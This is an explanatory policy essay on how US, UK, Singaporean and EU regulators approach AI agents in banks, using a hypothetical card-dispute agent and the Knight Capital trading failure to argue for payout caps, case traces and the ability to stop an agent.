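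The OCC bases its approach on the consequences of failure. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The April guidance would generally exclude such an agent too, because its definition of a model leaves out software that follows fixed rules without statistical or financial theory behind it.

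The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster list the factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use:

- the consequences of a decision and whether anyone can reverse it
- the effect on customers and on the bank's finances
- the agent's autonomy and the breadth of its permissions
- the sensitivity of the data and how well anyone can explain the results
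- where the system came from and what else depends on it

For the dispute agent, these factors would separate actions that a single accuracy score combines. Crediting $40 costs little and is mostly reversible. Accepting a merchant's evidence on a $9,000 claim involves far more money and is harder to reverse, because the bank usually can't recover the money through the card network after the filing deadline. A bank could put the two actions in different tiers even though the same agent performs both.

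The OCC's list suits agents better than the FDA's proposed grid because it counts reversibility separately and includes operating volume among the reasons for closer human control.

The OCC divides the framework into sixteen components. The table lists the six that matter most for the dispute agent. The suggestions in the middle column follow Morrison Foerster, and the last column is an interpretation of what evidence a bank could show an examiner.

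| Component | What a bank may consider | Evidence for the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | What the agent may do, which systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it | A list of its tools and limits, and a test in which the ledger rejects a credit above the limit |
| Human control | Approval before an action, or active monitoring by someone able to intervene | The time staff spend on each case and the share of planted errors they catch |
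| Model-risk extensions | Validation suited to systems that vary between runs, change often or depend on a supplier | Results from repeated runs, and a new set of tests before each model update |
| Testing | A range, rigour, frequency and independence that depend on how much the use matters | Tests of the whole agent, including hostile receipts, by people who didn't build it |
| Performance monitoring | Average performance and rare events that could cause material harm | A reinvestigated sample of refusals and a count of missed deadlines |
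| Operational resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from a failure, and putting right its effects | A timed shutdown on a working day, and a record of how soon customers got their money |

The OCC distinguishes between a person "in the loop", who approves each action, and a person "on the loop", who watches and can step in. The person on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. If the dispute agent handled 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day, one employee watching it would have about 14 seconds per claim. That might be enough time to notice a sudden run of large credits, but not to read a delivery receipt and compare the address.

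The model-risk extensions partly restore what the April guidance left out. Morrison Foerster report that some of the guidance's principles may still be useful for generative and agentic systems if banks adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their model-risk work. Outcomes analysis is the hardest principle to adapt, because an agent may make no prediction that validators can check later. A bank could create one by recording the agent's estimate of the bank's chance of winning before each chargeback. If the estimates are accurate, the bank should win about 700 of every 1,000 chargebacks given a 70% chance. For refusals, staff would still need to reinvestigate a sample.

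The OCC's framework also suggests that banks consider outside agents that use their channels. Customers may soon have their own agents file disputes, which could make evidence from past claims less useful, because a customer who once would have let a $15 charge go may have an agent that contests every such charge.

Most of the evidence in the table concerns technical performance, analytical validity and monitoring after release. The framework also covers permissions, cybersecurity, recovery from failure and other matters that the medical levels omit. But none of its sixteen components covers whether customers fare better than under the old process. The framework includes customer impact as one factor in classifying risk, which leads a bank to assess how much harm could occur. A bank could do that well without checking whether honest customers get their money sooner.

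The law fills a small part of this gap. The OCC reminds examiners that the technology doesn't change a bank's legal obligations. For a disputed debit-card purchase, US rules generally give a bank ten business days to investigate, or up to 90 calendar days if it provisionally credits the customer. Testers can therefore check the agent's timing against a public standard, but the rules are much less help in judging whether its decisions are right.

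### How hard examiners can press

Bank examiners can see far more of a bank than the FDA usually sees of a hospital. They can visit, read internal reports and interview the staff who run the bank's AI agents. In October, Reuters reported that three US regulators were asking banks about their use of advanced models, including whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

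However, two of those regulators have narrowed their supervision with new standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Examiners commonly criticize a bank by issuing a "matter requiring attention", which tells management to fix something. The OCC will now issue one only for practices that meet a listed standard, and must tailor it to factors related to financial risk (Compliance Alliance, *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*).

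The focus on financial risk suits an agent that pays false claims, because the bank loses money, but not one that wrongly refuses valid claims. If the dispute agent wrongly refuses 5,000 claims of $80, the bank is $400,000 better off, at least until a customer complains. Consumer-protection law still applies, but an examiner who looks mainly for threats to the bank's finances has little reason to look for customers who were wrongly refused. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop the limits on examiners' criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

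In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state regulators, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Many of these banks are small, and the federal guidance of April was aimed mainly at large ones.

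A small bank will probably buy its dispute agent from a vendor that holds most of the test results. Published questions let the bank demand answers before it signs the contract, while it still has some bargaining power. They also let an examiner compare banks that use the same product. But the playbook, like the OCC's framework, is a tool for inspection, so nobody has to satisfy it before the agent handles its first claim.

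### Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Unlike the US agencies, the Monetary Authority of Singapore expressly included generative AI and agents in the AI risk guidelines it proposed for all financial institutions in November 2025. Institutions would list their uses of AI and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. Controls would cover the system's whole life, from data and testing to monitoring and changes. The proposal leaves institutions to decide how much evidence is enough.

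In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority has applied model risk principles since May 2024 to banks approved to use their own capital models. Its definition of a model allows qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so an agent's decisions fit it more easily than they fit the American definition. The regulator also expects independent validation.

Another British rule, the Consumer Duty, comes closer to requiring evidence of real-world validity. Since 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority has used it to require firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor the outcomes they get. A bank using the dispute agent would therefore have reason to study customers who gave up after a refusal, who wouldn't show up in its loss figures. The duty applies whether a person, a fixed program or an agent serves these customers. It doesn't specify a trial or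 a comparison group, though, so a firm could monitor outcomes without learning whether the agent caused them. The authority's live-testing scheme helps firms plan such monitoring, but it is voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI. It treats software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except software that detects financial fraud. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. EU negotiators have postponed these duties too, in this case to December 2027. Providers of credit-scoring systems can check their own compliance, so no outside body has to review the evidence before release. Lenders must also assess how their use of the system could affect people's fundamental rights.

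An agent that grants loans would be covered, but the dispute agent probably would not, because deciding who bears the loss on a payment isn't credit scoring. Wrongly refusing a $9,000 claim could hurt a customer more than a slightly low credit score, so a list of uses can leave out decisions with serious consequences that the OCC's factors would cover.

European law is stricter than US device law about nominal human review. In a 2023 case about a German company that sold credit scores to lenders, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if the lender draws strongly on it. The company could not avoid the rules just because a lender's employee took the final step. US law, by contrast, can exempt medical software from FDA review if a clinician can check its recommendations, even if she rarely does.

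### Knight Capital and the rules for automated trading

For decades, financial firms have relied on software that acts by itself, mostly in trading. The best-known failure was at Knight Capital, a US broker that lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the firm the following year and described what had happened.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends them to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a disused trading function, and the new code reused a switch that had once turned that function on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted filled orders and had not retested the old function. When the market opened, the eighth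 server did not register that customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market.

The router received 212 customer orders and made more than four million trades while trying to fill them. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, but this made it worse by activating the old function there too.

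Knight needed to check what was running on all eight servers. Testing the new code more thoroughly might not have prevented the loss, because that code worked on the servers that had it. The case also suggests that restoring an earlier version can be dangerous. If a bank responds to a fault by restoring the dispute agent's previous model, the agent's tools and instructions may have changed since that model was last tested.

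Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't linked it to any automatic control that would stop the orders. By the end, the firm held positions worth more than $6 billion.

In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look erroneous. The broker must control these limits itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule.

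EU rules in force since 2018 are more detailed. A firm must test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from the live market, and then release it with preset limits on the number of instruments, the size of orders and the number of trading venues. Once the algorithm is running, the firm must also have:

- limits on the price, value and number of orders
- a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a named employee turns it back on
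- alerts within five seconds of a relevant event, with monitoring by someone other than the trader in charge
- a "kill function" that can cancel all unexecuted orders at once

These controls work even if no one understands why the algorithm acts as it does, which is the main reason to use them for agents. The three medical levels concern how likely an agent is to act correctly, while trading rules also limit the consequences when it acts incorrectly.

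Suppose the dispute agent normally gives 400 credits a day, averaging $80 each, or $32,000 in total. A fault makes it issue a credit every second. In 45 minutes it would pay out $216,000. If the ledger blocks all credits once the day's total reaches $50,000, the loss is far smaller, whatever caused the fault. The limit may also delay credits to honest customers on a busy day, such as the day after a large concert is cancelled. A bank can reduce these delays by letting staff raise the limit once they have checked the claims.

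A software throttle would also help the renewal clinic with its weekend backlog of blood tests. It would spread the work out, as staff do, by stopping the agent after 40 orders a day, the most the clinic can handle. It would refer urgent cases to a clinician.

But these limits work best when an agent does too much. A wrongful refusal moves no money, so it never reaches a cap. The bank would also need alarms for unusually low activity, such as a sudden drop in chargebacks filed. A cap on quantity also can't catch a single dangerous prescription for a blood thinner, because it looks like any other order.

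Stopping is also simpler in trading than in dispute handling. A broker that cancels its orders still has to deal with the shares it holds, but it can usually stay out of the market for an hour. When a bank switches off the dispute agent, customers' claims keep arriving and filing deadlines still apply. The bank needs trained staff who can take over, and it has to show that they can handle the volume.

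### Whether existing tools are enough

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, thinks examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI operates safely (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). He has a good case. Model risk management has a long record, examiners can ask for any evidence they need, and obligations to customers apply whether a person or an agent does the work. Supervisors can also change their questions as agents change. Congress might take years to pass a law, and the law's description of an agent could be out of date by then.

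In September, state attorneys general warned that AI threatens the financial system, and they want Congress to act. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance. The attorneys general have a strong point about the agencies' documents. Banks can depart from the April guidance without criticism, that guidance doesn't cover agents, and the November framework sets no direct expectations for banks.

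The disagreement is partly about whether questions are enough to change what a bank does. PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026) reports that Alexander Boyd, a lawyer at Polsinelli, has advised banks to prepare for examinations by recording what their AI tools may do, which customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down. If most banks follow such advice, a voluntary framework will have produced much of the evidence that a law could demand. Examiners most need to influence the banks that don't follow it, but the examiners' power to insist has narrowed.

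Knight's history partly supports each side. A binding rule was in force when the firm failed, so a law from Congress would not by itself prevent a similar loss. But the rule gave the SEC a clear standard to enforce, and examiners have no standard as specific for a bank whose dispute agent can issue credits without a cap.

The speed of progress is a better argument against requiring a particular test for agents, which could be obsolete within a year, than against requiring firms to cap what an agent can pay out, keep a trace of each case and be able to stop the agent. Those three requirements would survive a change of model because they don't depend on how the model works. The SEC's 2010 rule, for example, doesn't describe any trading algorithm, and brokers have replaced theirs many times since.
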